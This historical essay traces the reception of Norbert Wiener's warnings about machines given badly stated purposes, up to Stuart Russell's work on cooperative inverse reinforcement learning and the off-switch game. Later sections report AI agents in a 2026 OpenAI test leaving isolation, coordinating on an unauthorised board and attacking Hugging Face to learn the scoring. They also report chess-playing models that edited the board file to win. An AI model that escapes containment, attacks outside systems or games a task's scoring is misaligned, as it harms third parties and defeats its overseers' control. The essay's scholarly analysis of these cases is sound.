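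Samuel's distinction even helps to explain how this could happen. The officers can read the purpose they gave the program before they start it, and a careful staff would discuss it at length. They cannot review the subsidiary intentions in advance, because the program works these out as it runs. Samuel's assurance that both kinds of intention ultimately come from people establishes that people are responsible for the result, as Wiener had always said, but it does not help the officers find the mistake.

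Samuel's account of his program also supports Wiener's point about speed. According to Burck, Samuel insisted that the program was not superior to man in general. It beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it make in a few seconds "a detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He meant this to be reassuring, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the program has mysterious insight. But a person who needs years to repeat the analysis cannot check it before the program moves. In checkers, the worst result is a lost game, and Samuel could study the program's weights before the next one.

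Wiener had illustrated the same difficulty with the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener wrote that even if the charm for stopping it had been in the master's books, the boy might have drowned before he found it. Samuel's belief that people could always understand their machines amounts to saying the charm is in the books, which does not help someone who has to act at once.

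Samuel had a better case for most computers of 1960. They generally printed results for people, who had time to notice a foolish answer before anyone acted on it. Wiener's argument applied only to machines that acted by themselves and irrevocably, and he did not show that anyone was about to build one for an important purpose. He guessed that nonlearning automata were probably already in use for what he called push-button war.

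### Other experts' answers

Samuel's employer, IBM, sold computers, so he had an interest in the matter. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World." The headline suited Samuel, because a takeover by machines was the part of Wiener's case he could answer most easily. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man," and that some problems which seemed to need human intelligence should "in all justice" go to machines. His employer's interest is a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong. He held much the same view two decades later at Stanford University.

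The psychologist Ulric Neisser gave Burck a different answer to the fear of intelligent machines. He said that if machines thought as people did, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. A human decision-maker has many motives at once, and others expect him to do the right thing even in circumstances nobody foresaw. A computer works only on the problem it is given, and its programmer can prepare it only for situations he has anticipated. Neisser thought this did not matter in technical work, where the test of success is fairly simple, but was extremely important in military, economic or moral decisions. Like Samuel, he denied that computers resembled people, but he concluded that this made them dangerous. His argument is close to Wiener's, but it does not compare machines to slaves or genies.

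David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler made a similar case in *Science*. They argued that computers give prompt, neat, consistent judgments, so people are tempted to let them settle questions of value. For example, a highway department might choose a route by calculating physical costs and forget to ask whether the road would be ugly. They also worried that military computers would react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to decide. They wanted people to work out more exactly what they wanted from machines before relying on them.

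Burck considered this one-sided because it rested on supposition and not experience. He reported that some computer people complained that Johnson and Kobler assumed computer owners were vastly stupid or wanted to destroy themselves. He also argued that programming forces people to formulate their problems so thoroughly that they can hardly overlook a program's shortcomings, and that a company that handed its decisions to a machine would soon lose business to smarter competitors.

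The first argument has some merit, since writing down a purpose often reveals what is missing from it. But the programmer may not have thought of what is missing, as Wiener's owner of a bottle factory does not think to mention demand. Competition would eventually punish that owner, who goes bankrupt in Wiener's example, but it would not help a country that had let a computer start a nuclear war. Competition could also discourage caution, if a firm that made its machine wait for human approval lost customers to one that did not. Burck granted that only fools would ignore the warnings, and said that military experts were already studying the problem of speed.

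Robert Fano, the director of a large computing project at MIT, compared the computer with a knife, which can be a tool for eating or a weapon. He told U.S. News & World Report in February 1964 that nobody would ban knives because people can kill with them. Trying to stop computers, he said, would be like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and people could only build dams to control the flow. Wiener would have agreed that the inventions could not be undone. But the knife comparison leaves out the two features of automatic machines that worried him most. A knife goes where the hand moves it, so its user sees at once what it is doing, and nobody has to describe a purpose to it.

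### Wiener's later statements

Wiener does not appear to have answered Samuel directly in print, but he went on explaining his argument, and did so more carefully after 1960. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in the same issue of U.S. News & World Report as Fano's, he said that the program had systematically beaten its inventor only "until he learned a little more about checkers."

When the interviewer asked whether machines might get the upper hand, Wiener said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness." If people let a machine become smarter than they were, he said, it would be suicide, not assassination. Asked whether machines could declare war, he replied that they obviously would not unless people created "a setup by which they will." He no longer talked about slaves outwitting their masters, and Samuel could have accepted nearly all of what he said.

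Wiener kept the comparison with magic that Samuel had ridiculed. An automaton, he said, may give people what they ask for, but it will not tell them what to ask for. He had made almost the same point in his unpublished 1949 essay, quoted by Freethink, where he wrote that machines "will do what we ask them to do," even if people should have asked for something else. Magic in this comparison stands for taking wishes literally, so the fact that computers do not work by magic is no objection to it. Samuel himself said he had built a machine that follows instructions literally.

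He also suggested that military computers should show commanders what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and tell them when not to push it, rather than when to push it. This would leave the decision with people and give them time to think about the answers. The main difficulty would remain, because the computer would still have to predict a nuclear war without any experience of one.

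Samuel returned to the subject in 1981, when Pesi Masani, who later wrote a biography of Wiener, asked him to comment on Wiener's 1952 paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery." Samuel (1981) told Masani that it was very difficult to differ with Wiener as much as he did and still write a satisfactory review. He thought the 1952 paper was level-headed, but wrote that in later years, as in his 1960 article, Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation." Samuel thought these fears had turned out to be largely unjustified.

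Yet Samuel said that Wiener's 1952 conclusion was still valid: the dangers of the machine came from our own stupidity and shortcomings, which the machine embodied, rather than from "an independent will and purpose." A badly stated purpose is one of those shortcomings, so Samuel had accepted the basis of the argument he was calling paranoid. In a draft kept in the same file, he complained that people who shared Wiener's view were blaming the computer "for man's failings," although Wiener had blamed people all along.

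Their remaining disagreement was about how often human failings would lead to disaster, and neither had an estimate. By 1981 nothing had happened on the scale Wiener feared, which gave Samuel some grounds for confidence. But computers were not yet making many important and irrevocable decisions by themselves, so Wiener's warning had hardly been tested.

### Learned systems in 2026

Samuel acknowledged one possible exception to his argument. As Burck describes it, people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. Researchers were already building networks of artificial neurons, such as Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, whose connections grew stronger after successful responses. Samuel thought that making a reasonable copy of the brain this way was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

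Burck also estimated that a copy of the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. This was far too high even at those prices. His own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the cost would be about $1 trillion, one-millionth of the figure he printed.

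Today's leading AI systems are closer to Rosenblatt's machine than to Samuel's checkers program, though they are not copies of the brain. People wrote the checkers program's list of features, so Samuel could look at a weight and know that it referred to mobility, for instance. A large neural network learns its features in training, and very few of its numbers have a meaning that can be read directly. Its developers specify how it learns, but they do not write the rules by which it pursues a goal. Samuel's claim that machines derive their subsidiary intentions by "rules specified by the programmer" is therefore much weaker for these systems, as his exception implied it might be.

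An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

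Samuel could have called this a subsidiary intention, because finding out how the scoring works is a plausible step toward a high score. That explanation does not require the agents to have a will of their own. But no programmer had specified a rule for attacking another company, and the agents had been isolated to prevent them from working together. The timing also supports Wiener. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

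One incident in a hacking test cannot show how often such things will happen in ordinary use. OpenAI did have the power to contain the agents but, much like Wiener's patient with ataxia, it lacked the information it needed to act until a week after the attack had ended.

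## Whether the same warnings from someone else were heeded

Wiener's books sold well, and one won a National Book Award, but readers did very little about his warnings. His 1960 article led to no research programme on machines given badly stated purposes in his lifetime, and no government is known to have made policy because of it. His forecast about jobs got more official attention, mostly from people who had their own reasons to worry about automation.

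If Wiener's warnings were neglected because of his low standing among scientists, similar warnings from better-placed people should have had more effect, and audiences that admired him should have acted on his. People who rejected his warnings should have done so for reasons to do with Wiener himself, and interest should have returned only after his reputation recovered. These tests are rough because no two speakers differed only in standing.

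### Turing, Good and Weizenbaum

Alan Turing gave his warnings nine years before Wiener's article in *Science*. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a lecture that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May and repeated on 3 July, Turing mainly argued that it was not unreasonable to call digital computers brains. But he also discussed the danger that machines might become more intelligent than people. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought this remote but "not astronomically remote," and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a radio discussion programme made in Manchester, saying that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

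The regular panel on that programme included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who could have taken up the point, but there is no sign that anyone began work on it. Turing proposed nothing that his listeners could do. He had just become a Fellow of the Royal Society and had far more practical experience of computers than Wiener, but the public hardly knew him because his wartime code-breaking was still secret. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reports that the BBC producer doubted his talent as a broadcaster, and that no recording survives. He was convicted of homosexual offences in 1952 and died in 1954, so he had very little time to pursue the subject.

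I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He meant a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Suppose that the first redesign takes two years and that each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

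2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …,

which never exceeds four years, however many redesigns there are. If each redesign takes as long as the last, progress stays steady. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, but that depends on improvements continuing to get easier or faster.

Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. Wiener had warned about control in a leading scientific journal five years earlier, so either Good thought Wiener was making a different point or the article had made little impression. Good was a respected statistician who had no quarrel with the computer builders, but his proviso did not lead to a research programme on control either. The proviso was also easy to overlook, because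 he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

Joseph Weizenbaum is a better comparison because he worked at MIT and belonged to the computing profession. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists took it seriously as a possible treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that there were things computers ought not to do, even if they could. He also quoted Wiener's 1960 article on machines that people cannot understand in time, and wrote that the possibility Wiener described had become a reality in large programs.

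Many people read Weizenbaum's book, but it did not change the direction of artificial intelligence research. John McCarthy called it "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. Weizenbaum's position at MIT and his skill as a programmer did not keep his argument from being dismissed. Criticizing his colleagues' research probably also lowered his standing. If the same thing happened to Wiener, his low standing was partly a result of his warnings.

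Turing, Good and Weizenbaum got no better practical response than Wiener, who was better known to the public than any of them at the time. This counts against Wiener's standing as the main explanation for the response to his warnings. But Turing and Good were describing machines that did not exist, and Weizenbaum was asking people not to build some that might, so their warnings could have failed for different reasons than Wiener's did.

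### Reuther and the auto workers

Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers listened to Wiener sympathetically. *Forces of Production*, Noble's history of industrial automation, describes what led Wiener to write to him. In the spring of 1949 Philip Alger of General Electric asked Wiener for advice on automatic controls and invited him to lecture, and in May another engineer there also asked him to speak. Wiener refused both. He then tried a union researcher he knew and an official of the typographers' union, without success, before writing to Reuther on 13 August.

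Wiener's letter to Reuther described the automatic factory he had outlined in *Cybernetics*, and added that the computer could be adapted to a different job by changing the instructions on its tape. He gave the same estimate of ten to twenty years as in his 1950 book, but only two years if a war took workers out of the factories. He suggested that the union might help make the machines and keep the profits for an organization dedicated to the benefit of labour. If Reuther preferred to suppress the ideas, Wiener would support that too.

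Reuther answered four days later in a telegram that Noble (1995) prints in *Progress without People*. He said he was "deeply interested" and asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit after the union finished negotiating with Ford. SNAC's *Norbert Wiener papers* records correspondence between them from 1949 to 1952. In July 1950, soon after the Korean War began, Wiener warned Reuther that some businessmen and military men saw war preparations as a chance to get rid of unions and social reforms.

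The UAW eventually developed a policy on automation. UAW-CIO's *Automation* (1955), a report to a union conference in Detroit in November 1954, includes an introduction by Reuther and a convention resolution. In April 1955 the C.I.O., of which Reuther was also president, held a conference in Washington. According to *Fourth International*, its main purpose was to press Congress to investigate. The invited speakers included a senator, the editor of *Automatic Control* and Donald Campbell of MIT, but not Wiener.

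In 1955 Reuther told a congressional committee about an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. TIME's *Automation* reports that he expected electronic controls to run entire plants and offices and wanted the government to plan for this before it caused mass unemployment. His warning was very close to Wiener's, but he did not need Wiener to tell him about the problem, because Ford had been installing automatic machinery in its engine plants for years and his union's members could see the results.

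Reuther adopted neither of Wiener's proposals. A union would have needed a great deal of capital and many engineers to manufacture computers, and it could not have stopped other people from developing ideas that Wiener said were "very much in the air." The union could bargain, and in 1955 it won an agreement from Ford to supplement the unemployment benefits of laid-off workers. This was a sensible response to temporary layoffs, but it gave workers no control over the machines.

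Oil refining shows why Wiener wanted unions to act early. In March 1959, Texaco started up the first computer designed to control a refinery, at Port Arthur, Texas. Noble reports that the number of production workers at American refineries fell 27 per cent, from 112,500 in 1957 to 81,900 in 1964, while productivity rose. The oil workers' union went on strike over jobs and work rules, but automation had made strikes, its main source of leverage, much less effective because supervisors could now run the plants. During the 1962 strike against Shell, the company's Houston refinery ran at nearly full capacity, and the union had to accept the loss of 433 jobs.

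The federal government took up the question in 1964. *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (U.S. Senate, 1964) records July testimony on a proposed national commission on automation, which Congress created that August, five months after Wiener's death. Its members included Reuther and Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM. The commission concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work." It recommended help for people who lost their jobs but did not expect automation to cause general unemployment. Officials therefore heard the warning about jobs from a politically influential union leader, considered it at length and rejected the gloomiest part of it.

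### Advice to India

India gave Wiener the kind of respect he often lacked at home. Basu invited him on behalf of the Indian Science Congress Association in June 1953 (*Indian Science Congress Association Invitation to Wiener*, 1953), and he visited that winter. *Norbert Wiener and Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis* (Adamson, 2012) describes his friendship with Mahalanobis, the founder of the Indian Statistical Institute, who told Wiener he had been trying for many years to bring him to India. Wiener returned for seven months in 1955–56 and gave nearly sixty lectures.

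The lectures dealt mostly with ergodic theory, harmonic analysis and prediction. In a letter arranging the visit, Mahalanobis (1955) wrote that Wiener was doing work that would interest Indian statisticians and students of probability. Mahalanobis evidently valued him chiefly as a mathematician, much as American mathematicians did. During the visit, Wiener developed his theory of predicting several signals at once, and his lectures changed the direction of the Indian statistician Gopinath Kallianpur's research.

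Wiener also advised India about industry. Factories were already making the outskirts of Delhi ugly, and he feared that India would repeat the misery of England's industrial revolution with even poorer workers. He thought Indian scientists were as good as any, but that the country lacked "the non-commissioned officers of science and technology," the skilled technicians a conventional factory needs. An automatic factory would need only some first-rate engineers and a small group of expert maintenance workers. India could train them within a few decades, but building a large class of skilled factory workers able to earn a decent living would take much of a century.

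Wiener wrote that he had been told Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, was interested. Freeman Dyson went further in the New York Review of Books in 2005, writing that Wiener's advice was producing results as India became a centre of information technology. Dyson also credits him with advocating technical institutes, but the first of the Indian Institutes of Technology opened in 1951, two years before Wiener's visit, so he cannot have inspired it. Adamson points out that in the 1950s India had little of the technical workforce Wiener wanted, and that by the end of the century it had a leading one, but calls any estimate of his influence speculative.

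Economic planning provides a more direct test. Mahalanobis drafted the framework of India's Second Five-Year Plan in March 1955, between Wiener's first and second visits, and gave priority to steel and other heavy industry. He admired Wiener and had already discussed planning in cybernetic terms in 1950, yet his plan looked more like the smokestack industrialization that Wiener wanted India to avoid. As in the Soviet Union, admirers could use Wiener's vocabulary without taking his advice. The comparison is limited because Wiener was advising India to build automatic factories, not to be wary of them. A poor country also had practical reasons to make steel before trying to run factories by computer.

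### The reasons people gave

Scientists who dismissed Wiener sometimes did so for personal reasons. Steve Heims heard several call him eccentric, and McCarthy did not want him as a guru. According to Noble, Wiener's colleagues still admired his science but dismissed his social writing as amateurish "philosophizing," which some took as a sign of approaching senility. Noble gives no source for this and had little sympathy for MIT's links with industry and the military, so his account is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what Heims heard. The complaint about philosophizing concerns Wiener's expertise more than his personality.

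People who explained their disagreement in detail generally discussed the argument, as Arthur Samuel did in 1960. According to John Markoff's article in The New York Times, the paper's Sunday editor, Lester Markel, invited Wiener in 1949 to describe the ultimate machine age, was dissatisfied with the draft and asked for another. Wiener rewrote the essay, but the paper never printed it, apparently because of a mix-up. Markel may have had unstated doubts about Wiener, but an editor who strongly objected to him is unlikely to have asked him for two drafts.

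*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a web post from about 2013, set out the usual economic case against Wiener's warning about unemployment. It was part of a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In the post's example, a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labour make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, the same 30 units can make fifteen of each. Some workers move from hot dogs to buns, and everyone can keep working. The post concluded that Wiener had ignored such adjustments and relied on one argument that seemed strong to him.

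The example works only if people want the extra food and displaced workers can make buns. A reader of the post replied that Wiener had in mind machines that could replace an average person's judgment, which did not yet exist. If such machines could do both jobs for less than a person can live on, moving workers to the other job would not help. Another reader noted that the share of American men working or looking for work had fallen from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to about 70 per cent. The post's writer replied that longer education, longer retirement and more women working could explain much of this. The exchange took place before computers could do many of the office tasks they do now, so it applies only to the machines of that time.

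The published record probably understates personal reasons for ignoring Wiener. A scientist could tell Heims in private that he didn't take an eccentric seriously, but he would have looked foolish publishing that as a refutation. Some people may also never have read the argument because they disliked Wiener, and they would have left no written criticism of it.

### The return of the 1960 article

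Weizenbaum used Wiener's 1960 article in 1976, and Noble discussed Wiener's politics and his letter to Reuther in 1984. Neither had to wait for Wiener's reputation to recover. But both were critics of technology, and artificial intelligence researchers still paid little attention to Wiener's argument about purposes.

Conway and Siegelman's biography considerably improved Wiener's reputation in 2005 but did little for his 1960 article. In his long review, Dyson praised Wiener's warnings about jobs and wrote that his nightmare of a few giant computers determining the fate of societies had not come true. He did not mention learning machines or badly chosen purposes. Wiener's standing was no obstacle, since Dyson knew and respected his work, but in 2005 it was hard to see why the 1960 argument should be urgent.

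Interest grew over the next decade. In December 2012, an independent scholar working on the philosopher Karl Popper found the unpublished Times essay in the MIT archives. MIRI noted in a post soon afterwards that Wiener's fears about the sorcerer's apprentice resembled its own. In June 2014 the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, held a conference in Boston on Wiener in the twenty-first century. In their address, printed in part in *Technology and Society*, Conway and Siegelman pointed to robots that learned and to two MIT researchers' claim that computers were destroying jobs faster than they created them. Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation* (2018) revived the letter to Reuther because of AI and proposed that unions should steer the direction of automation.

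The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell did most to bring the 1960 article into AI research. He co-wrote the field's standard textbook, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an outsider. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote as first author with Russell and others, opens with Wiener's sentence about being sure of the purpose put into the machine. It proposes that a robot should try to satisfy a person's preferences without assuming it already knows them. Russell explained the idea to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), which also quotes Wiener.

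A second paper by the same group, "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), shows how uncertainty can help. Let U be the value to a person of some action the robot is considering, and let doing nothing be worth 0. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or let the person decide. If the person knows U and permits only actions worth more than nothing, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the values the robot considers possible. The left side is what the robot expects if it lets the person decide, and the right side is the best it can expect by deciding for itself.

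Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of doing harm, valued at −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A person who can stop it in the bad case raises the average to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot does better by letting the person decide. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 expects to gain nothing by asking, even if it is wrong. If waiting for an answer lowers the uncertain robot's average by 5, asking is worth only 3, less than acting at once, so it will go ahead. Wiener had worried about both a machine with a fixed and faulty purpose and a person who answers too slowly.

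Russell and his colleagues had turned Wiener's sentence into the research that nobody had pursued in 1960. They needed neither Wiener's mathematics of prediction nor any enthusiasm for cybernetics. Russell's standing no doubt helped, but Good and Weizenbaum had also been respected, and their warnings produced nothing comparable. By 2016 companies were using programs that learned from large amounts of data and made decisions, so it mattered in practice what those programs were actually optimizing for.

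Efforts to restore Wiener's reputation played some part. For *Possible Minds* (2019), the literary agent John Brockman asked 25 scientists and other writers to consider AI in light of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Russell's chapter is called "The Purpose Put Into the Machine." The physicist Seth Lloyd called his "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever," which suggests that he doubted Wiener's judgment but still found his subject important. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about AI systems rather than Wiener, then brought Wiener's warning to more readers.

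Other people's old warnings also attracted new attention. *Mocking AI Panic* sets Turing's remarks of 1951 beside a 2014 statement by Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek, Max Tegmark and Russell that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history. Writers on AI safety rediscovered Good's paper too. Turing had become a national hero by then, while few people outside his field had heard of Good. Since both men's warnings were revived at about the same time despite this difference, progress in AI explains the revival better than any change in Wiener's reputation does.

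Some AI models have since behaved much as Wiener warned, so engineers would have to deal with the problem even if they had never heard of him. In 2025 researchers at Palisade Research told AI models to win against a strong chess program. Instead of beating the program at chess, some of the models changed the file that recorded the position of the pieces. This is close to Wiener's 1954 example of a chess machine that is free to change the rules. In a more serious case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

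| If low standing explains the neglect | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar warnings from people in better standing should have fared better. | Turing, Good and Weizenbaum prompted no research programme or policy on control at the time. Their warnings differed from Wiener's, and Weizenbaum lost standing by criticizing his colleagues. | Mostly fails |
| Audiences that admired Wiener should have acted. | Reuther answered within days and the union later made a policy on automation, but it used neither of Wiener's proposals. India honoured him and put heavy industry first. | Mostly fails |
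| People who dismissed him should have given personal reasons. | Some did so in private. Critics who published detailed objections mostly argued about jobs or machines, though print is likely to hide personal motives. | Partly holds |
| Interest should have revived only after his reputation did. | Weizenbaum used the 1960 article in 1976. The biography of 2005 did not bring it back into AI research, but more capable machines did, with help from Russell's standing. | Mostly fails |
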